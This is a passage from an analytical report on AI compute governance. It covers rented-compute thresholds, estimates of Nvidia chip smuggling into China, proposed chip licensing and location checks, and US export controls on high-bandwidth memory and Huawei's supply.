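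The simplest solution is to count every hour, whatever the customer uses it for. The November rule mostly does this, since its threshold depends on computing power and the customer's headquarters. As a result, a Chinese company running a harmless chatbot uses up the same allowance as one training a frontier model. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, so someone still has to check that a customer who claims the exemption is actually running one.

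Counting every hour has the further advantage of including the computation a model uses to answer. Developers can now improve results by increasing this computation, so that the model reasons for longer or produces many answers and chooses the best. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more computation per answer. At the November limit, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take less than six weeks. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a developer could stay far below a training threshold and still produce a very capable system.

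Caputo made a related argument in early 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. If progress came increasingly from reasoning and other methods, laws tied to the size of those runs would miss it. A limit on rented hours is less affected, because the extra reasoning also takes hours. However, each answer can be computed separately, so serving a model is even easier to split among providers than research is. A small enough model can also run on the user's own computer, where no provider can see it.

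A limit on rented compute hours would mainly restrain developers who need a very large, connected system for weeks or months. It would do much less to stop someone from using an existing model.

### Customer privacy

Companies put trade secrets and personal data on rented computers, so they have good reason to object to providers inspecting what they run. Ansari notes that this privacy problem is worse for serving models than for training them, because monitoring individual requests could reveal what users ask. Monitoring is also less practical for serving. A training customer typically signs a large contract for a long job, while a model in service may receive a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs.

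A provider can avoid most of this loss of privacy by using its billing records. To apply the November threshold, it needs to know who owns the customer and how much capacity the customer has rented, but it doesn't need to read prompts or examine models. A high threshold also leaves out students and small firms. Customers lose more privacy if the law depends on the purpose of the work, because an honest customer may then have to show the provider what it is doing.

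### Providers in other countries

A licensing rule for American cloud companies alone would send customers to foreign ones. The November rule reaches foreign data centres because it applies to controlled chips anywhere in the world, including those inside foreign-made servers. BIS can also pressure other governments. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

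The approach works only as long as foreign providers need chips that the United States controls. A provider that had enough Chinese-made accelerators or relied on smuggled chips could ignore the threat of losing American supplies. Ansari's survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI use found none adequate against a provider with the resources of a capable state.

There may also be a gap inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

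In its first weeks, the rule appears to have affected more business than it formally covers. Sellers of Nvidia chips have reportedly told rental companies they will not supply them if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, even though the law allows some. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's own earlier limit was half of a customer's chips. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

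Suppliers may be refusing lawful business because refusing is safer than working out where the threshold lies. That makes the control stricter in practice than as written, at least for now. It also leaves more capacity for other customers. Thousands of Nvidia B300 accelerators have gone up for sale, many meant for data centres with Chinese customers. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in the month to 26 November, but the rule had been in force for only a week of that month, so it may not explain the whole fall.

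It is too early to know what Chinese developers have lost. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train their models in China and serve them from foreign data centres. In that case, the rule would have moved training to data centres that American officials find harder to monitor, and its effect on the models would depend on how many good chips the developers could get in China.

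## Chips that users own

Accelerators that a developer buys instead of renting are equipment, unlike the solvent a drug producer must keep buying. The 1988 drug convention barely regulates equipment, yet most of the effort to control AI inputs has gone into accelerators.

If officials miss a diverted consignment of a precursor, traffickers can make only so many batches before it runs out. A diverted chip stays useful to its new owner for as long as it works, and nobody can reverse the sale.

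### What one chip produces

An accelerator's working life ends when it breaks, or when newer chips do the same work so much more cheaply that the old one isn't worth its electricity. Assume five years, with the chip busy 70% of the time. It then supplies

5 × 8,760 × 0.7 ≈ 31,000 compute hours.

At about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP an hour, that is 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. About 3,300 such chips would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations over their lives, the threshold at which California's frontier AI law applies. If the chips lasted only three years, reaching that threshold would take about 5,400.

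A chip's long life also weakens the effect of a higher price. Two alleged smuggling schemes listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) involved Nvidia H100s worth about $25,000 each, or about 80 cents an hour over 31,000 hours. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which adds 40 to 80 cents an hour. A buyer who expects to use a chip for five years may well think the extra worth paying.

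### The installed stock

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.) This implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents, or between 19 and 26 million because the 3% is rounded. The total has grown since.

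Under the same assumptions, 22 million H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations a year, more than 250 times the number used to train Grok 4, although most of that capacity goes to other work.

A complete ban on new sales would at first leave all of these chips running. If sales had been level for years and every chip lasted five years, a fifth of the stock would retire in the first year of the ban. Because sales have grown quickly, most chips are young and less than a fifth would retire. The ban would still hurt developers who need ever more compute to stay at the frontier.

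### How many chips reached China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. At that time, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China during 2023, and it expected larger smuggling operations to follow.

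CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025, and Epoch AI then built a new model of chip smuggling.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
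| CNAS | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Took the CNAS figure | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, its researchers added up the chips in every case from indictments and press investigations where someone had allegedly diverted chips or could not account for them, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Second, they followed CNAS in multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the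 second 700,000.

The agreement between the three estimates adds only limited confidence, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for half of its own. The share of smuggling that is detected is also close to a guess. Epoch AI's median is 25%, which it supports with evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all of the nearly 300,000 had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a true total of about 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million.

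Two cases make up almost 90% of the known total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company, though the indictment specifically places only $510 million of them in China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but a gap in the accounts doesn't show where the goods went, as UN inspectors learned in Iraq. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the US Justice Department are still investigating.

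Large-scale smuggling is no longer in dispute, and Huang conceded it at the same hearing. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips were about a third of China's AI compute, which implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, or 9% of the world's AI compute. The controls may therefore have kept China well short of what it would have bought, but they still let through a significant amount of compute. At the rate assumed above, the smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, could perform 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year, eight times what Grok 4's training took. Nobody could use all of them for one training run, because dealers sold many in small lots to scattered buyers.

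### How the chips got there

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) reviews American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors describe a method similar to the one Iraq's buyers used. A front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a customer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the goods on to China. Eleven people face charges and two have pleaded guilty. In the oldest case, the front company was a Florida firm whose name suggested it was an estate agent.

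The most recent of the four led to an arrest in October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses the owner of a small technology company of using false documents and third countries to ship servers, and the FBI alleges that he sold them to the Chinese government. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure" and describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. The Taiwanese case and the largest American one both involve people inside the supply chain, whom customer checks would not catch.

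Smugglers also have an advantage in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal. Dealers there can therefore advertise, and in 2024 reporters found between 70 and 100 of them doing so.

Nvidia has trouble tracking its chips even when it tries. Huang told the senators that diverted chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". The chips usually leave the factory inside other companies' servers, which may sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to open every box, and it stopped selling to the company.

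The US government has responded by treating transit countries as a risk in themselves. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Smugglers can move to another country, as traffickers did when governments tightened precursor rules, but honest firms are less free to move. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia complained of "vilifying an entire region" because customers who had already passed background checks now face another round.

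### A licence that runs out

A chip might be regulated like a chemical if it needed a licence that was used up by computing. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described a licence that would let a chip do a set amount of computing and would then need renewal. CNAS (2024) proposed similar "operating licenses".

The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences and sign each one with a secret digital key. Each licence would be a short file that identifies one chip and specifies how many operations that chip may perform. The owner would download the file and load it onto the chip. Engineers call the idea offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the issuer.

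A security module, a protected circuit attached to the chip, then checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this chip and that the owner has not used it before. As the chip works, the module counts operations and subtracts them from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or runs very slowly until the owner loads a new licence.

Before renewing, the issuer can ask who has the chip and where it is. CNAS suggests denying renewal if the owner obtained the chip in breach of export controls or will not take part in a legally required check.

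Suppose each licence covers 90 days of normal use, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the chip in the earlier example. The issuer would make about 20 decisions over the chip's life instead of one. A smuggler who diverted the chip the day after a renewal would get a twentieth of its lifetime output. The owner's stock of permitted computing would run down with use, as a stock of solvent does, and a refusal to renew would take full effect within a few months. An owner who ran the chip at half the normal rate could make the allowance last 180 days, but would get no more computing from it.

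Metering is a milder version that keeps the counter but not the shut-off. The owner sends signed readings to the regulator, which compares them with what the owner has declared, much as chemical weapons inspectors compare a plant's activity with its paperwork. A meter cannot stop a smuggled chip from running, and counting operations, whether through a meter or a licence, does not show whether the chip is being used for a chatbot or a weapons programme.

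rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* adds another option, selling chips in fixed sets with limited bandwidth to prevent unauthorised training of powerful models. This would need no renewals at all. But the same proposal warns that some of these mechanisms may take years of research before anyone can build them securely.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are much closer to use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

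*ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres, which rules out China.

The test can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may also come from a nearby chip on a congested network. An owner can also delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The proof of identity is the weak point, because someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another machine in Malaysia answer for it.

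Estimates of the method's accuracy range from about 20 miles at best to about 50. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to tell whether it is in Singapore or in the nearest Malaysian data centres. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and Nvidia could add the function to existing chips by updating their built-in software.

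A chip still in its box cannot respond to the check. The check would have flagged Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips as unresponsive, but someone would still have had to look for them.

### Objections and replies

Owners have physical possession of the chip for years and can try to defeat its protections. Supporters reply that similar protections already work. CNAS (2024) notes that they keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These examples are only partly reassuring, since hobbyists have repeatedly broken the iPhone's restrictions and a government laboratory has far more resources.

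The effort needed to unlock many chips depends largely on whether an attacker has to repeat the work for each one. If unlocking one took a skilled technician a day, unlocking 660,000 would take about 2,600 working years. If the attacker found a software flaw that all the chips shared, unlocking each additional chip would take almost no extra effort.

Critics also fear that any such mechanism gives hackers a way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports compulsory location checks, replies that these can use channels that data-centre owners already rely on to manage their chips, with software that the owner can inspect and control. It also quotes the Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, which states that nothing in it requires a "kill switch". This is a good answer for location checks, but not for expiring licences, which have to be able to switch the chip off. Someone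 who stole the issuer's key could license any number of smuggled chips, and an attack that blocked renewals could halt hospitals and banks as well as AI developers.

Foreign customers may prefer a chip that no American can turn off. Supporters of location checks make nearly the opposite case. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners who can prove where their chips are should face less paperwork. Similarly, the American reseller with the hub in Malaysia says it will adopt tracking if that helps its customers get approval. High prices on the Chinese black market suggest that buyers will put up with a lot to get Nvidia's chips, but those chips have no expiry date, so the prices are weak evidence of demand for chips that have one.

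These controls are hard to apply to the 22 million H100-equivalents already installed. An update can add a location check, but a smuggler has no reason to install it, and a chip without a suitable security module cannot enforce a licence. The problem would shrink as the world's stock of chips grew. If the stock doubled every year, chips sold before the scheme began would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three.

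The hardest objection to answer is that a government able to refuse to renew a smuggler's licence could also refuse a newspaper's, or an ally's during a trade dispute. CNAS would apply operating licences mainly to specialised data-centre chips, sparing ordinary computers, and a law could make renewal automatic unless a court objected. Even so, the issuer would have more control than any precursor authority has. A factory refused a chemical shipment still has its remaining stock and may find another supplier, but a chip can accept licences from only one issuer.

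### Nvidia's software and the bills in Congress

Nvidia already has a location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It began as optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Chinascope reports that Nvidia says the data flows only one way, so its servers cannot control the chip.

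On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its location verification tool at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The tool now monitors just over 100,000 chips. Even if each had the computing power of two and a half H100s, together they would provide only about 1% of the computing power of the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

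Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to a prohibited country. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

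A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the sponsors needed to add both bills, and a third on chipmaking machines, to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one.

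The Chip Security Act could still produce a weak control. In the version that a House committee approved in March, Commerce may choose periodic audits of data centres instead of electronic checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that operators who know when an audit is due can move chips beforehand. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement would then apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would apparently miss chips already abroad that stay with their present owners.

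## High-bandwidth memory

A Chinese company that cannot get enough Nvidia accelerators can turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. HBM is closer to a precursor than the accelerator is, because a chip designer has to keep buying new stacks to make more accelerators. But the company that buys the accelerator gets the memory as part of a machine that lasts for years.

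### Why accelerators need it

A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies it with numbers. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950DT can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second and read 4 terabytes a second from memory. To produce a token for one user, the chip reads each weight it holds and performs about two operations with it. At one byte per weight, it can read 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> weights a second, enough for only about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. The processor therefore uses about 0.8% of its capacity and is idle the rest of the time.

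Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of a weight does work for all of them. If the processor can perform *F* operations a second, the memory supplies *B* bytes a second and *n* users share each reading, the share of the processor's capacity in use is

2*nB* / *F*,

up to a maximum of 100%. The 950DT needs 125 users to reach that maximum. Its sister chip, the 950PR, has the same processor but memory that supplies only 1.6 terabytes a second, so it needs about 310. Each user's conversation also takes up memory, and a chip may run out of room before it has enough users to keep it busy.

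Training uses each weight for many tokens at a time, so memory speed limits it less, but capacity still matters. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would fill 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Its weights alone would need at least three chips with 144 gigabytes each, or five with 96, and training has to store other data too.

### Three suppliers

An HBM stack consists of several chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer grinds the chips down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, bonds them on top of one another and connects them through tiny vertical channels filled with copper. A packaging firm then mounts the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with fine wiring. The short distance and fine wiring allow thousands of connections, far more than a circuit board could carry. Nvidia's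 Blackwell accelerator has two large processor chips and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

Small failure rates per layer add up quickly in a stack. If each layer has a probability *p* of working and bonding properly, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For eight layers, a 99% success rate per layer gives 92% working stacks, but a 95% rate gives only 66%.

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. A newcomer must make advanced DRAM, stack it with few failures and pay for very expensive factories. Epoch AI expects the three firms to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. A Chinese newcomer also has trouble buying equipment, because the United States restricts some machines that etch the vertical channels.

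### The control of December 2024

The United States restricted HBM exports to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2, calculated as

bandwidth (gigabytes per second) / area (square millimetres).

A stack that moves 300 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This is above the limit, so an exporter needs a licence to send it to China. All HBM then in production also exceeded the limit. BIS chose to limit density rather than total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

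The rule reaches Samsung and SK hynix because it applies to foreign-made stacks that depend on American technology. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. It presumes approval for other companies' operations there.

One exception uses the kind of accounting found in precursor controls. A supplier based in the United States or an allied country may send less advanced stacks, with a density below 3.3, directly to a packaging plant in China without a licence, but may not sell them through a distributor. The plant must return the packaged chips to the supplier, which counts the stacks in them, unless the plant belongs to a firm from an approved country. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, as when 10,000 go out and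 9,850 come back, the supplier must stop doing business with that plant and chip designer until it has explained the gap. It must report an unexplained gap to BIS within 60 days. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) announced a separate filing code for exports under the exception, so officials can pick them out in trade records.

This accounting excludes some memory already packaged with a processor. If the package's main function is processing, BIS classifies it by the power of the processor and ignores the memory. BIS argued that the existing limits on chips were "sufficient" for such goods. They are sufficient for a powerful accelerator, which needs a licence anyway, but they don't cover a weak processor with good memory attached.

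### Thirteen million stacks

BIS issued the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. Chinese firms used the time to buy. They built up a stockpile of 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung, which reportedly shipped 7 million in that last month, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025).

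Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the 7 million stacks were enough for up to 875,000 of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips of all types that year. Iraq also bought ahead when it expected tighter controls, but it had to guess when they would come, whereas BIS published the date of its controls in advance.

Epoch AI has estimated how long the stockpile lasted. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that 80% of chips survive packaging. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used the stock to make about 300,000 older chips with four stacks each and 610,000 of the 910C, which would have taken

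(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) / 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks.

That left 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 of the 910C. SemiAnalysis had expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, it lasted into 2026, so it weakened the control for more than a year.

### Huawei's output under the control

Huawei's production grew despite the control. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the company will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

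| Chip | Source of its memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | The stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips don't use HBM, and more than a quarter depend on a stockpile that will soon run out. Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year.

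The last row is little more than a guess, and Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". Epoch AI assumed that the unusual rise in revenue at two Samsung distributors came entirely from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, then converted that revenue into a number of chips. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would correspond to a third as much memory.

To see how much memory matters, Epoch AI compared Nvidia's production with what Huawei could make using Chinese HBM alone. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times as much computing power in total. For 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which would reduce the total gap to about 100 times. More memory would help Huawei considerably, but its weaker processors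 would still keep it far behind.

These ratios do not isolate the effect of the HBM control, because Chinese memory makers started years behind their rivals and would have had less HBM even without the control. SemiAnalysis reports that Beijing pressed in trade talks for looser rules on HBM, but not on chipmaking tools or access to TSMC's factories, which is better evidence that the control hurts China.

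### Chinese-made HBM

China's best hope of replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), its largest DRAM maker. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecast that Chinese manufacturers together would supply enough for about 600,000 chips that year, assuming that 70% of their output was usable.

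Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, which relies on ZDNET Korea, reported that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the next version. Foreign manufacturers were already moving on to HBM4.

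At the end of October, CXMT was preparing to start regular production of HBM3E, although only 20 to 30% of its output worked, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). The news came from unnamed sources, who told Reuters the yield was just over 20%, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E несмотря на низкий выход* (2026). A factory with a 25% yield has to start 2.8 times as many units as one with a 70% yield to get the same number of good ones. CXMT's willingness to go ahead at such a yield shows how badly Chinese chip designers need the memory.

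Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. AI Frontiers thought that either CXMT or Huawei and its partners might make most of it. More than a year later, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, and that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

Both statements are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips using Chinese HBM in 2026. That estimate is based on CXMT's planned factory capacity, so it may be too high. Some of Huawei's custom memory may also not be HBM at all. In what appears to be a photograph of the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

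Someone could settle the question by taking the new chips apart. A teardown of the 910C found memory from Samsung and SK hynix inside.

### Memory attached to weak processors

In November 2026 The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that smugglers had begun to exploit the rule's treatment of packaged memory by attaching restricted stacks to processors too weak for a data centre. Buyers in China then recovered the memory and threw the processors away. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) adds that the process damages many stacks.

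The gap had long been public knowledge. A post on the forum SemiWiki described it in April 2025, about four months after the control took effect.

Nobody knows how much memory arrives this way. The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei's customers and others who know the company's supply chain, but the technology site TechRadar pointed out that the report did not give volumes, cite seizures or name companies. Samsung and SK hynix said they comply with the export rules, and SK hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

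The report also contains the best available price for diverted HBM. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. This is one dealer's figure, but it implies a severe shortage. At that price, the four stacks in the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. Huawei would struggle to build a large business on memory this expensive unless it charged far more for its chips.

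According to The Information, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own high-bandwidth memory, and has told some that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The method resembles the use of designer precursors. In both cases the seller avoids the form that the rule lists, and the buyer still gets the useful input after some further work. But a designer precursor is a new substance that regulators may not know about until a laboratory identifies it. The smuggled memory is the same product in different packaging, so an inspector who knows what to look for can recognise it.

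That makes the gap easier to close. A regulator could require a licence for any package that contains controlled memory, with an exemption for approved products. It could also check whether the processor is fast enough to use the memory it comes with. This is similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of whether a country's chemicals are of a type and quantity that suit their stated purpose.

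Either change would cover some legitimate trade. BIS notes that HBM sometimes goes into consumer electronics, and a chip for a specialised task may need fast memory but little computing power. Sellers would have to explain such products in advance.

The American rule of November 2026 did not make this change. It exempts HBM sold on its own from the new licence requirement for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. It does require chip factories and packaging firms to check some chip designers more closely, but those checks are meant to catch advanced processors passed off as ordinary ones and may miss a processor that really is weak.

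### Doing without HBM

Chip designers can also use other kinds of memory, as they did in the 950PR. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper kind of DRAM that CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, the same as the 910C, but reads it at half the speed.

Huawei deals with the lower speed by designing the chip for one of the two stages of answering a question. A model first processes the whole prompt, using each weight for many tokens at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to read the weights again for each. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to the second. A data centre with both chips needs less HBM than one that uses HBM in every chip.

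This is only a partial substitute, and Huawei seems to agree. Its published plans to 2029 include no further chips with slower memory. Huawei also plans to reach a memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes a second by the end of 2028, nine times that of the 950PR.

CXMT is shifting towards another alternative, custom and three-dimensional DRAM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026), which again cites ZDNet Korea. Chinese firms have made samples, but nobody knows whether the design can match HBM in running AI models, what it will cost or how many of the chips will work.

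A designer can also put less HBM on each chip. Huawei would then need more processor silicon per gigabyte of HBM, and could run short of capacity at SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors. Better software could reduce the need for fast memory, but Nvidia's customers would benefit from it too.

### The shortage of 2026

HBM is scarce everywhere. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* describes a "once-in-four-decades shortage" of memory. The shortage has affected even Nvidia, which Epoch AI assumes will take 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Early reports listed its Rubin Ultra accelerator with a terabyte of memory, but the company is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes.

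Scarcity makes it easier to deny memory to a particular buyer. A supplier with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning one away, so it has less reason to lobby against the control or ignore doubts about a customer. In a glut, the same refusal could leave the supplier with unsold stock.

But smugglers also earn more in a shortage. When a stack that cost a few hundred dollars sells for $4,000, the difference easily covers middlemen's fees and losses from damaged goods. Some of that price increase would have happened without any control, because lawful prices were rising too.

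Licensing delays and mistakes can also hurt honest buyers more than they would in an ordinary year. A company whose licence is late cannot simply buy from another supplier, and finished processors may sit in a warehouse until the memory arrives. Because a mistake could hold up a whole product, a stricter licensing system would need fast decisions and a way to appeal.

### HBM against the six conditions

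HBM does best on the number of suppliers. A regulator that worked with three companies could follow nearly all the world's production, at least until CXMT produces much more. Lawful need is also fairly easy to estimate. A designer that plans 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, and expects 80% to survive packaging, needs

100,000 × 8 / 0.8 = 1 million stacks.

A buyer who ordered 2 million would need to explain why. Few precursor authorities can check orders this precisely, because the same solvent may go into hundreds of products.

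As with accelerators, a large order does not identify a frontier developer. The same memory stacks go into chips used for frontier training, small chatbots and scientific research, so officials would have to track the finished accelerators to tell these uses apart.

HBM is difficult to replace in the most capable chips, but Huawei has shown that a designer can make useful chips without it. Foreign HBM will also become easier to replace as Chinese production grows. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia from Chinese HBM. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get in China, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11%.

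The control's clearest failure was that it allowed a stockpile to build up, which a regulator could have limited. Requiring compliance immediately would have eliminated the month in which Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks, and temporary licences could have protected honest firms with goods already on order. The stock is now nearly used up, so the control should affect Huawei more in 2027 than it has so far.

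Chipmakers use up high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as they produce chips. Huawei needs new memory for each chip, so a refusal to supply it can reduce its output within months once its stocks run out. An AI developer buys memory already built into accelerators and needs no more to keep them running. A control on HBM therefore limits how fast the stock of accelerators can grow, and it restrains a frontier developer only when the developer needs more accelerators.

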